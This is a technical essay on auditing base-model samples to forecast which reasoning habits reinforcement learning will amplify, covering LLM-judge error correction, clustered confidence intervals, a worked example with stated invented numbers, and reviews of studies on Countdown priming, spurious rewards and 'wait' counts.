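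Reading a few dozen labeled rollouts before trusting any total can catch labeling errors. In *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) reused the four habits with a newer judge, GPT-4.1 mini. They print the judge's instructions for subgoal setting under the title for backward chaining, and vice versa. Their table lists 1,707 instances of backward chaining in a base model's responses and only 9 of subgoal setting, which is strange for ordinary math problems. If the code contained the same swap, those two columns are reversed.

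### Prompts, templates and length

The prompts should be a random sample of the training problems. Qu's initial check missed Gemma's rare successes because it used test problems. The template, temperature and length limit should also match the planned training run. Gandhi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with at most 1,024 tokens per response, as they did in training.

The length limit matters because many habits appear late in a response. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) allowed more than 32,000 tokens when counting self-reflection, to avoid cutting off late reflection. But if training will stop responses at 1,024 tokens, the audit should too, because training can't reward anything the model would have written after that.

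Taveekitworachai and colleagues show how much the prompt alone can change a behavior's count. They gave the base model Qwen2.5-7B the same problems with no added instruction, and again with instructions to reason, plan, write code, recall knowledge or list examples first. They counted every instance of verification and backtracking, but for code and reasoning they recorded only whether a response contained any.

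| Instruction | Verification instances | Backtracking instances | Responses with code | Responses with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | 30 | 193 | 711 |
| Reason first | 201 | 31 | 31 | 716 |
| Plan first | 156 | 60 | 38 | 659 |
| Write code first | 223 | 66 | 704 | 1,130 |
| Recall knowledge first | 274 | 79 | 88 | 1,289 |
| List examples first | 453 | 114 | 68 | 1,304 |

The threefold difference in verification counts between the lowest and highest rows is probably partly an artifact. The benchmarks contain 811 problems, yet the last column reaches 1,304, so the number of responses seems to differ between rows. Dividing by the number of responses with reasoning roughly corrects for this, and verification then ranges only from about 0.20 to 0.35 instances per response. The effect on code remains after the same correction. The number of responses with code is about 27 percent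 of the number with reasoning when there is no instruction, 4 percent with the instruction to reason, and 62 percent with the instruction to write code.

A mismatched prompt can make training appear to have an effect it didn't have. With the reasoning instruction, the judge found code in 31 of the base model's responses. After reinforcement learning with the same instruction, it found code in 34, so training barely changed how often the model wrote code. Without the instruction, the base model produced code in 193 responses, and comparing the trained model's 34 with that number would make it look as if training had nearly eliminated code.

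### How many rollouts per prompt?

With a budget of 1,600 rollouts, an auditor could sample 1,600 prompts once each. This would give the most precise base rate, but no way to compare rollouts with and without the behavior on the same prompt. Sampling 200 prompts eight times each makes that comparison possible and matches a common group size in training. With only 25 prompts and 64 rollouts each, a few unusual prompts could skew the estimate. Each prompt is a cluster, and *GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual methods of calculating the error.

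The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Beam's developers needed only a few dozen scored groups for their forecasts. That is plausible for common habits such as heavy formatting. But 48 groups of eight contain 384 rollouts, and a behavior with a base rate of 0.5 percent would appear in only about two of them.

### Labeling by keyword, program or judge

Keyword matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time. *ReflCtrl* (2025) splits each response at blank lines and marks a piece as reflection if it contains a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". *From Emergence to Control* uses a list of 17 terms, including "recheck" and "reconsider". In outputs from DeepSeek-R1, "wait" accounted for about 97.2 percent of detections.

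The word "wait" is neither necessary nor sufficient for reflection. A model can substitute its answer back into the equation without writing "wait", and it can write "wait" out of habit or because the problem is about a bus queue. Other markers are no more reliable. In one DeepSeek-V3-Base response that Liu and colleagues present as an early "Aha moment", the word "Aha!" appears where the model finds a useful identity, not where it corrects anything. To count self-reflection, they cross-checked keyword detection against a language model's labels. Counting only rollouts that both methods flag would remove many false positives but would also miss more real cases.

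A program is the best labeler when the behavior has a mechanical definition. It can count markdown headings exactly, or run submitted code on tests the model never saw. No such program exists for hedging or flattery, so most auditors will use a language model as the judge.

### How judge errors distort a rare behavior's count

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of rollouts with the behavior that the judge flags, and specificity is the share without it that the judge correctly leaves unflagged. Write θ for the true base rate, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the share of rollouts that the judge will flag as

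$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose the true rate is 0.5 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. Of 10,000 rollouts, 50 show the behavior and the judge flags 45 of them. It also flags 2 percent of the other 9,950, which is 199. The reported rate is therefore 2.44 percent, almost five times the true one, and about 82 percent of the flags are false.

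The bias changes direction for common behaviors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when it is above. For this judge, the crossover is at 16.7 percent, so two behaviors with true rates of 1 percent and 60 percent would look closer in frequency than they are.

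Solving the equation for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, named after the authors of a 1978 paper:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With a flagged rate of 2.44 percent, the correction gives (0.0244 − 0.02)/0.88, or 0.5 percent, which is the correct value. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is not much better than chance. Estimates for rare behaviors can be unreliable even with a good judge, because the numerator is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the judge's specificity were 98.5 percent, the same flagged rate would imply a base rate of 1.06 percent, and if it were 97.5 percent, the corrected rate would be below zero.

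Specificity has to come from rollouts that people have labeled by hand, so it has its own error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of judged rollouts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of hand-labeled rollouts with and without the behavior. When θ is small, the specificity term has nearly full weight and the sensitivity term has almost none, so it makes sense to label mostly rollouts without the behavior. In this example, labeling 500 of them would still leave a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 25,000.

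Published corrections have failed in this way. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and no correction can recover a rate from zero flags.

For rare behaviors, it takes less work to have a person read the flagged rollouts. In the example, the person reads 244 rollouts and confirms 45. Dividing 45 by the 10,000 rollouts sampled gives 0.45 percent, and dividing that by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 0.5 percent. This calculation doesn't need specificity because the reader has removed the false flags. The auditor still has to estimate sensitivity, and known cases of a rare behavior are hard to collect. An auditor can instruct the model to produce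 some, but a judge may recognize these more easily than natural ones.

People who label samples by hand shouldn't see the judge's verdict. They did see it in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, which acknowledges that this pulls labels toward the judge. Sensitivity and the flagged rate must also be measured over the same unit. *Catching One in Five* measured sensitivity per pattern of defect but the flagged rate per conversational turn, so it treats its correction as an order-of-magnitude illustration. An audit that needs the share of rollouts with a behavior should measure sensitivity per rollout.

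*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that one set of error rates can in principle serve for several models, if the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them. This makes it easier to compare a checkpoint before and after training, but assuming equal error rates would be risky where training changes how the model expresses a behavior, as it did for Qwen's verification. Hand-labeling a fresh sample from the trained model would show whether the judge's error rates had changed.

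### Scoring the same rollouts

A high count does not show whether a behavior earns reward. In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labeled six behaviors in a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Base, on problems that only the trained model solved. The self-reflection behaviors contributed very little to those successes.

The auditor should run the planned reward on every labeled rollout. For each prompt that has rollouts both with and without the behavior, the auditor subtracts the average reward without the behavior from the average reward with it, then averages the differences over these prompts. The Beam team expresses the result in units of the reward's standard deviation within a group and calls it g.

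Judge errors that are unrelated to reward shrink this difference. With the judge from the earlier example, only 18 percent of flagged rollouts show the behavior, so a true advantage of 0.30 would appear as about 0.055. The sign would be right, but a small audit could easily miss an effect of that size. Errors that depend on reward are worse. For example, the judge may be more likely to flag careful checking in a solution that ends correctly. The auditor should hide the reward from the judge and compare the judge's error rates on rewarded and unrewarded rollouts.

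### An interval for the count

A sample of 800 rollouts with two hits gives a rate of 0.25 percent. The textbook 95 percent interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). That gives −0.10 to 0.60 percent, and a negative frequency is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this method for small samples. The Wilson interval behaves better:

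$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With z = 1.96, it runs from 0.07 to 0.91 percent. (A sample with no hits at all needs separate treatment.)

But the Wilson interval assumes that the rollouts are independent, and rollouts from one prompt usually aren't. A coding problem with a badly written test may tempt the model into special-casing on most attempts, while a clean problem never does. The eighth rollout on either problem adds little to what the first seven showed. *GYROval* gives the standard measure of this loss, the design effect:

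$$1 + \rho(k-1)$$

Here k is the number of rollouts per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two rollouts on the same prompt. Each rollout counts as an independent observation when ρ is 0, and all the rollouts on a prompt together count as one when ρ is 1. With eight rollouts per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so 800 rollouts estimate the base rate about as precisely as 178 independent ones. *evalci* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated sampling.

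An auditor can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by calculating the behavior's rate on each prompt, then dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of prompts. This is a simple case of the clustered standard errors that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related questions. For small clustered samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* offers a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own rate.

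Per-prompt rates are worth reporting as well as the pooled rate. Eight hits in 800 rollouts give a pooled rate of 1 percent whether they come from eight different prompts or from all eight rollouts of a single prompt. In the second case, the behavior may be absent from the other prompts, and no prompt has rollouts both with and without it for GRPO to compare.

### A complete audit on invented numbers

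The numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans to train a model on math problems with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. An auditor wants to predict whether training will make the model more likely to check its final answer against the problem. The auditor samples eight rollouts from the base model on each of 200 training problems, using the training template, temperature and length limit. A rollout counts as checking if the model substitutes the answer back or recomputes it by another route, whether or not it writes a phrase like "let me check".

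The judge flags 256 of the 1,600 rollouts, or 16.0 percent, but the flags are spread very unevenly across the 200 prompts. On 108 prompts, none of the eight rollouts are flagged, and on 14 prompts at least six are. If every rollout had the same 16 percent chance of being flagged, about 50 prompts would have no flags and almost certainly none would have six or more. The rates per prompt have a standard deviation of 0.252, so the standard error of the overall rate is 0.252/√200, or 1.8 percentage points. Treating the rollouts as independent would have given 0.9 percentage points.

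To measure the judge's errors, the auditor has 600 hand-labeled rollouts from an earlier audit of the same checkpoint. The judge flagged 180 of the 200 with checking and 12 of the 400 without it, so sensitivity is 90 percent and specificity is 97 percent. The corrected base rate is

$$\frac{0.16 + 0.97 - 1}{0.97 + 0.90 - 1} = 14.9\%$$

Putting the clustered error into Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95 percent interval from 10.6 to 19.3 percent. An auditor could instead simulate the errors, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does for a classifier that compares reviews of scientific papers. That study resamples whole papers 10,000 times, redraws the classifier's sensitivity and specificity each time, and reapplies the correction. An auditor would resample whole prompts rather than papers.

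The judge flags all eight rollouts on five prompts, which leaves 87 prompts with both flagged and unflagged rollouts. On those 87, flagged rollouts receive 0.15 more reward on average than unflagged ones, with a standard error of 0.05. Judge errors have shrunk this difference to roughly four-fifths of its true size, so the corrected advantage is about 0.18. Rewards within a group have a standard deviation of 0.40, so g is 0.18/0.40, or 0.45.

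To predict the size of the change, the developer uses the Beam team's version of the softmax growth law, in which the log-odds of a behavior with current frequency π rise by about 2κηgπ(1 − π) per batch. An earlier run of the same recipe gave a learning constant κη of 0.01, and the new run will last 600 batches. From a starting frequency of 14.9 percent, the equation predicts that 30 percent of rollouts will include checking by the end.

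| Quantity | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged rollouts | 16.0% | 12.5% to 19.5% |
| Base rate after correction | 14.9% | 10.6% to 19.3% |
| Reward advantage among flagged rollouts | 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Reward advantage after correction | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Advantage in standard deviations (g) | 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Checking after 600 batches | 30% | roughly 15% to 55% |

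The last range combines the errors in the base rate and g as if they were independent. It leaves out any error in the learning constant and assumes that g stays fixed for the whole run.

The uneven spread of flags across prompts is a reason to expect a result below 30 percent, because growth depends on the mix of rollouts with and without checking on each prompt. The pooled rate gives π(1 − π) = 0.13, but the average over individual prompts is only about 0.08. If the learning constant came from a behavior spread more evenly across prompts, growth would start about 40 percent slower than the pooled rate implies, and checking would end up closer to 22 percent.

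The developer therefore writes down, with the date, that checking will become more common and will probably reach 15 to 55 percent after 600 batches, more likely in the lower half of that range. The developer also records the checkpoint, the prompts, the judge and its instructions, and the plan to have people label a new sample from the trained model to measure the judge's errors again. Without this record, the developer could easily choose a keyword list or definition afterward that makes the forecast look right.

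## Do verification and backtracking in base samples predict gains from training?

Gandhi and colleagues defined four reasoning habits (verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining) to explain why the same reinforcement learning helps one model far more than another of similar size. They argued that the model that improved more already had these habits before training. Their experiments make a good case for counting the habits in advance, at least on one task, though the counts predict less than they first seem to.

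### Two models learn Countdown

Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The puzzle needs little mathematical knowledge, so success depends mostly on how well the player searches.

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for 250 steps with four rollouts per puzzle. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the expected reward. A correct answer earned 1 point, with a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting.

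Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for Llama. A forecast based on the starting scores would have predicted similar results.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits at substantially higher rates than the small Llama. Its rates also exceeded those of Llama-3.1-70B, a far larger base model that had more of the habits than the small Llama but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's score rose along with its verification and backtracking, while the small Llama showed little of either.

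But Qwen and Llama differ in much more than their habits. Their pretraining data was different, and Qwen's may have included more worked problems. That could have produced both the habits and the faster learning, even if the habits had no effect on learning.

### Planting the habits

To test for causation, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama the habits and then repeated the training. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles using backtracking alone, backtracking with one of the other three habits, or all four together. They then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 examples of one of these styles, a step they call priming, so reinforcement learning started from a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. Priming with backtracking examples let Llama improve substantially during reinforcement learning and match or exceed Qwen.

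Two control datasets tested whether fine-tuning itself or longer responses could explain the gains. One had empty reasoning sections, and the other filled them with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real examples. Llama reached only about 30 to 35 percent after priming with either dataset, roughly the same as with no priming, so neither explanation could account for the gains.

Another dataset contained the four habits but only wrong solutions. After reinforcement learning that still rewarded correct answers, Llama did just as well with this priming as with priming on correct solutions, so it hadn't simply learned right answers from Claude. But the examples might have taught Llama a search procedure specific to Countdown.

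The last experiment addressed this by changing the pretraining data. Gandhi and colleagues had a larger Qwen model label 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text, and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there. They then used one of the collections, OpenWebMath, to build two datasets of 8.3 million tokens. One was rich in the four habits and the other had almost none. The larger Qwen model rewrote both into the same format of question, thought and answer. They continued Llama's pretraining on each dataset, then trained both resulting models on Countdown. The model pretrained on the habit-rich dataset performed about as well as Qwen, while the other improved only a little.

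These interventions establish that changing how often Llama shows the habits changes how much it gains from the same training. That supports a causal role for the habits in Countdown, which the comparison of two models could not establish. It is less clear that the habits are needed in other tasks. Countdown is close to pure search, and a player who can't drop a failing combination has few other ways to find a solution. The list of habits also depends on the task. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reused these categories but replaced backward chaining with enumeration because backward chaining was not relevant to its task.

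### Two habits rose and two fell

After priming with all four habits, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. Priming had introduced all four into the starting checkpoint, so their presence there wasn't enough to predict which would increase and which would decrease. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the priming data combined that habit with only backtracking.

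This fits the idea that a habit's growth depends on its reward relative to the alternatives. Verification may have been more useful alongside backtracking than the other two habits were, so those two declined only when verification was available. Gandhi and colleagues did not report the reward of rollouts with and without each habit on the same puzzles, which an auditor would need to test that explanation.

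They conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviors that appear in successful rollouts. This requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't predict which behaviors will become more frequent.

### Reflection without better answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers described a well-known "aha moment" during reinforcement learning, when the model began to stop and reconsider its work. Liu and colleagues gave 500 math questions to several base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained, and found self-reflection in nearly all of the models. Reinforcement learning made self-reflection more frequent in R1-Zero, but the base model already showed it.

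Qwen2.5 models often expressed reflection with "double-check" and "check again", while Llama models tended to use "think again". A keyword list built from one family's samples could therefore undercount reflection in another and make that family look like a poor candidate for training.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether reflection was associated with correct answers in R1-Zero. They selected questions on which at least one of eight responses contained reflection, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. In nearly half of these comparisons, the reflective responses were no more accurate. This comes close to measuring reflection's reward advantage directly, but only in the trained model. Reflection could have received more reward earlier in training and lost its advantage as the other responses improved.

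Longer responses are not good evidence of reflection either. GRPO usually divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length. A long wrong response is therefore penalized less per token than a short one, so training does less to discourage habits that add length. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO kept lengthening responses after reward gains had slowed, and that removing both this division and the division by the standard deviation of rewards stopped this growth. They also found the length division in the PPO code of verl, the training library that Gandhi and colleagues used. It could explain some of the growth in Qwen's response length on Countdown, although Llama's responses grew much less under the same rule.

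A different experiment on Llama-3.2-3B suggests that habits are only part of what prepares a model for training. Liu and colleagues continued its pretraining on mathematical text that they had not filtered for the four habits, and then applied reinforcement learning. These are its average scores on five math benchmarks:

| Starting checkpoint | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
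| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3% | 6.8% |
| With added math text | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| With added math text, then question-and-answer text | 0.14% | 20.7% |

The checkpoint that started with the lowest score ended with the highest. Adding mathematical text helped here even though it wasn't filtered for the habits, while Gandhi and colleagues' control text improved Countdown scores only a little. The most likely reason for the difference is that the benchmarks require mathematical knowledge and Countdown mostly doesn't, but the amounts and kinds of text also differed.

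### When the reward carries no information

In the experiments described so far, the reward gave at least some reason to expect a useful habit to become more common. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that reason in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems on which the model scored 49.4 percent before training.

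| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting checkpoint's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that was the most common one | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box command | 13.8 |

To explain these gains, Shao and colleagues looked for habits that changed during training. In 65.0 percent of its responses to MATH-500, the starting checkpoint wrote Python code, then wrote what it guessed the code would output, since it had no way to run any. They call this code reasoning. Responses with code were right 60.9 percent of the time and responses without it 28.0 percent. (Their table gives 35.0 percent for the second figure, but only 28.0 is consistent with the overall score.)

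Under most of the rewards, code reasoning rose to about 90 percent within 15 steps. It rose more slowly under the random reward but eventually reached 95.6 percent. Under the ground-truth reward, it rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. A forecast from the starting rollouts would have been right about the early rise but wrong about the end of the run.

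Shao and colleagues also changed the frequency of code directly. Forcing each response to begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. They also gave the format reward only to responses without Python, and the gain from that reward disappeared. The same restriction left the gain from the incorrect reward intact on MATH-500 but reduced it on harder problems. Code therefore explains part of the improvement. If accuracy with and without code had stayed fixed, the rise in code frequency to 95.6 percent would have added only about 10 points, roughly half the gain from the random reward.

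### Other models, other directions

The same rewards gave very different results in other model families. The performance of Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. Several of these models never wrote code on these problems, so training had no code-writing to amplify.

Two models wrote code in nearly every response and did worse when they used it:

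| Starting checkpoint | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without | Code under the ground-truth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | Fell |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT (fine-tuned) | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | Fell |

The hypothesis that training amplifies common habits fails on the last two rows, where the most common habit declined. The accuracy gap predicts the initial direction in all three. These accuracies pool all the problems, so they could partly reflect which problems a model used code on. But forcing Qwen2.5-7B to use code cut its score from 41.6 to 22.2 percent, which suggests that code hurt that model. On average over the rewards that changed its strategy, 93.9 percent of its later improvement came from problems where it switched from code to language.

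Reward-based forecasts may be able to explain the results with incorrect and format rewards, since both rewards depend on what is in the response. A rollout that reaches a common wrong answer may be more orderly than one that strays from the problem, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the right answers. Responses that use code could earn more reward under either rule. An auditor who scored the starting rollouts with the actual reward, as an audit requires, might detect this.

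The random reward is a coin flip that rewards rollouts with and without code equally on every prompt, so code has a reward advantage of zero. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, this doesn't favor correct answers, because most of the penalized ones are correct too and GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. Both growth laws and the covariance theorem therefore predict no systematic change in code frequency, but it rose from 65.0 to 95.6 percent.

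### Can clipping explain it?

The first version of *Spurious Rewards*, from June 2025, left the mechanism open but examined one candidate. In the revision of February 2026, Shao and colleagues put it forward as their explanation. The candidate is clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. For each token, the objective contains

$$\min\left(wA,\;\text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

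where A is the advantage, ε is the size of the limit, and w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the rollout was sampled. At the first update, w equals 1. Developers often make several updates on one batch, and w drifts as they do. Once w rises above 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token up, though a negative one still pushes it down. Below 1 − ε, the reverse holds.

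When clipping uses ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 2 percent gets no further upward push above 2.4 percent and no further downward push below 1.6 percent, so with random rewards the two limits roughly balance. A token at 90 percent has no effective upper limit, since that would be 108 percent, but it still has a lower limit of 72 percent. Random rewards therefore tend to raise its probability, which means clipping favors tokens that the model was already nearly certain to produce.

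The argument is looser for habits than for tokens. The choice to write Python may depend on an early token whose probability is closer to 65 percent, and the upper clipping limit can restrain that token, so the case for habits depends more on experiments. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, two of which gave each batch only one update. None of these runs reproduced the rise in code over 650 steps. But unclipped runs varied widely between random seeds, and some improved or got worse by chance. Distinguishing a steady bias from random drift would take many runs of each kind.

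If clipping is the cause, a forecast based on reward advantage omits an effect that favors common habits and matters most when the reward barely distinguishes between rollouts. An auditor could estimate this effect by briefly running the planned recipe with coin-flip rewards and counting the habit again. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such baselines for checking claimed gains, and they would work equally well for checking claimed amplification.

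### Was it memory?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offered a different explanation, that Qwen's training data contained the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 54.6 percent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 percent correctly, without being given the full question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent and answered 2.4 percent correctly. On a benchmark released later, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

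They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which the model could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data was collected, the weak and spurious rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the ground-truth reward did clearly better.

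This is strong evidence that MATH-500 exaggerated how much the model learned from the random reward, but it doesn't explain why code became more common. Contamination can explain a higher score once the model drifts toward familiar solutions, but not the drift itself, which clipping could cause. The two explanations are partly compatible, since contamination is mainly about the score and clipping is about the increase in code.

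The prompt template also accounts for some of the score. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of templates, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0 percent on MATH-500 when given the question with no template. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8 percent after training with random rewards, which is about the same. Their companion post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved performance by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. Wu and colleagues argue that much of the apparent gain from training was adaptation to the template.

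Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improved under incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo models did not. It treats the improvement as initial evidence of contamination, which assumes part of what is in dispute. Its memorization test also showed a weaker effect in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes another group's experiments, in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes reduced performance. A survey, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), adds a third position, which holds that the clipping bias is too small to matter, that the strength of the starting model explains the gains, and that the gains also appear outside the Qwen family. The survey calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

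Wrong labels don't reliably help, either. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model entirely on incorrect, model-generated labels. The average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with clean labels, yet accuracy got worse. The paper's explanation is that the labels rewarded mistakes the model already favored. The frequency and reward hypotheses make the same prediction here, because the common behavior was also the rewarded one.

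### Gains with and without "wait"

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, the broadest recent test of reflection counts, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted the word "wait" in samples from 120 models and checkpoints, including many pairs from before and after reinforcement learning. They counted the word rather than relying on language-model judges because one of the two judges they tried produced the opposite trend from human labelers.

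Eighteen of the runs began from base models that almost never wrote "wait". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and in 17 of the runs the word remained nearly absent. Other phrases for reconsidering, such as "hold on", didn't take its place. These runs and several others show how weakly the word's frequency is tied to the gain:

| Starting checkpoint | MATH-500 accuracy, before and after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
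|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen3-4B (base) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B (base) | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B (base) | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write "Wait" | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

Using "wait" as a sign that a model was ready for training would have ruled out the Qwen2.5-32B run, which had the largest gain in the table. That gain is large partly because the template lowered the starting score. The result doesn't refute Gandhi and colleagues, because "wait" is a poor measure of verification and backtracking.

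The word became common in only one of the 18 runs, the one with Qwen3-4B. Kou and colleagues found it once in 434,190 tokens sampled from the base model, and suggest that the habit was latent because Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with a lot of reasoning text. Usually, the word came from training data. In OLMo-3, it was nearly absent after the first stage of pretraining and appeared 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens after the next stage, which included reasoning traces.

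For the last row of the table, Kou and colleagues planted "Wait" by fine-tuning on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with it. They thought length might confound the result, because almost half of the fine-tuned responses hit the token limit and received no reward. With a much higher limit, the word still almost vanished from finished responses. In Countdown, by contrast, planted backtracking had increased, possibly because it helped solve the puzzles, whereas an extra "Wait" at the start of a sentence contributed little.

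Even where "wait" became more common, its meaning changed. Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into partial solutions and checked whether OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1 to 73.7 percent after errors and from 19.9 to 25.4 percent after correct steps. The increase therefore reflected both better error detection and more frequent use of the word in general.

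The best evidence that habit counts predict whether training will work comes from Countdown, where Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits and the gains changed with them. On broader mathematics, models with almost no visible reflection made large gains, so a low count is a poor reason to predict failure. The counts were worse at predicting which habit would grow. Habits present at the start rose or fell depending on what the reward favored, and in one case the training recipe alone changed the direction. Starting from the same OLMo-3 base model, 400 steps of the developers' own training raised the rate of "wait" to 1.58 times its starting value, while 400 steps of Kou and colleagues' GRPO without a KL penalty lowered it to 0.81 times.

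## When several styles are present, which one does training select?

The pretraining data of Qwen and Llama isn't public, so experiments on those models can't show where a behavior came from or how common it was in the training text. Several groups have avoided this problem by training small models on text they chose or wrote themselves. They know the source of each solution style and can see which one reinforcement learning selects.

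### Code or prose?

For *Echo Chamber*, Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch. Besides general mathematical documents, the pretraining mixtures contained different amounts of three collections of solved problems:

- TinyGSM, 12.3 million problems, each solved by a Python function that always has the same name;
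- OpenMathInstruct1, 1.8 million problems, solved in Python code between special tags;
- OpenMathInstruct2, 14 million problems, solved in prose.

A program could therefore label each rollout by looking for the function name or the tags, and count the rest as prose. Zhao and colleagues applied PPO directly to these base models, using grade-school word problems and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. One style usually replaced nearly all the others. The 150M model pretrained on all three collections switched to TinyGSM code during its first pass through the training problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during the switch.

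Three runs show how poorly the starting frequency predicted the winner:

| Base model and solved problems in its pretraining | Most common style at the start | Most accurate style at the start | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M: TinyGSM, four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged code (62%, against 28% for TinyGSM code) | TinyGSM code | TinyGSM code |
| 150M: TinyGSM, eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Tagged code, with similar shares | TinyGSM code | Tagged code |
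| 1B: all three collections | A code style (prose was the rarest) | TinyGSM code | Prose |

The most common style won in only one of the three runs, and the model's accuracy fell in that run. Zhao and colleagues picked these runs as contrasting cases, so one in three is not an estimate of how often the most common style wins. In most of their 150M runs, the style with the highest initial accuracy won.

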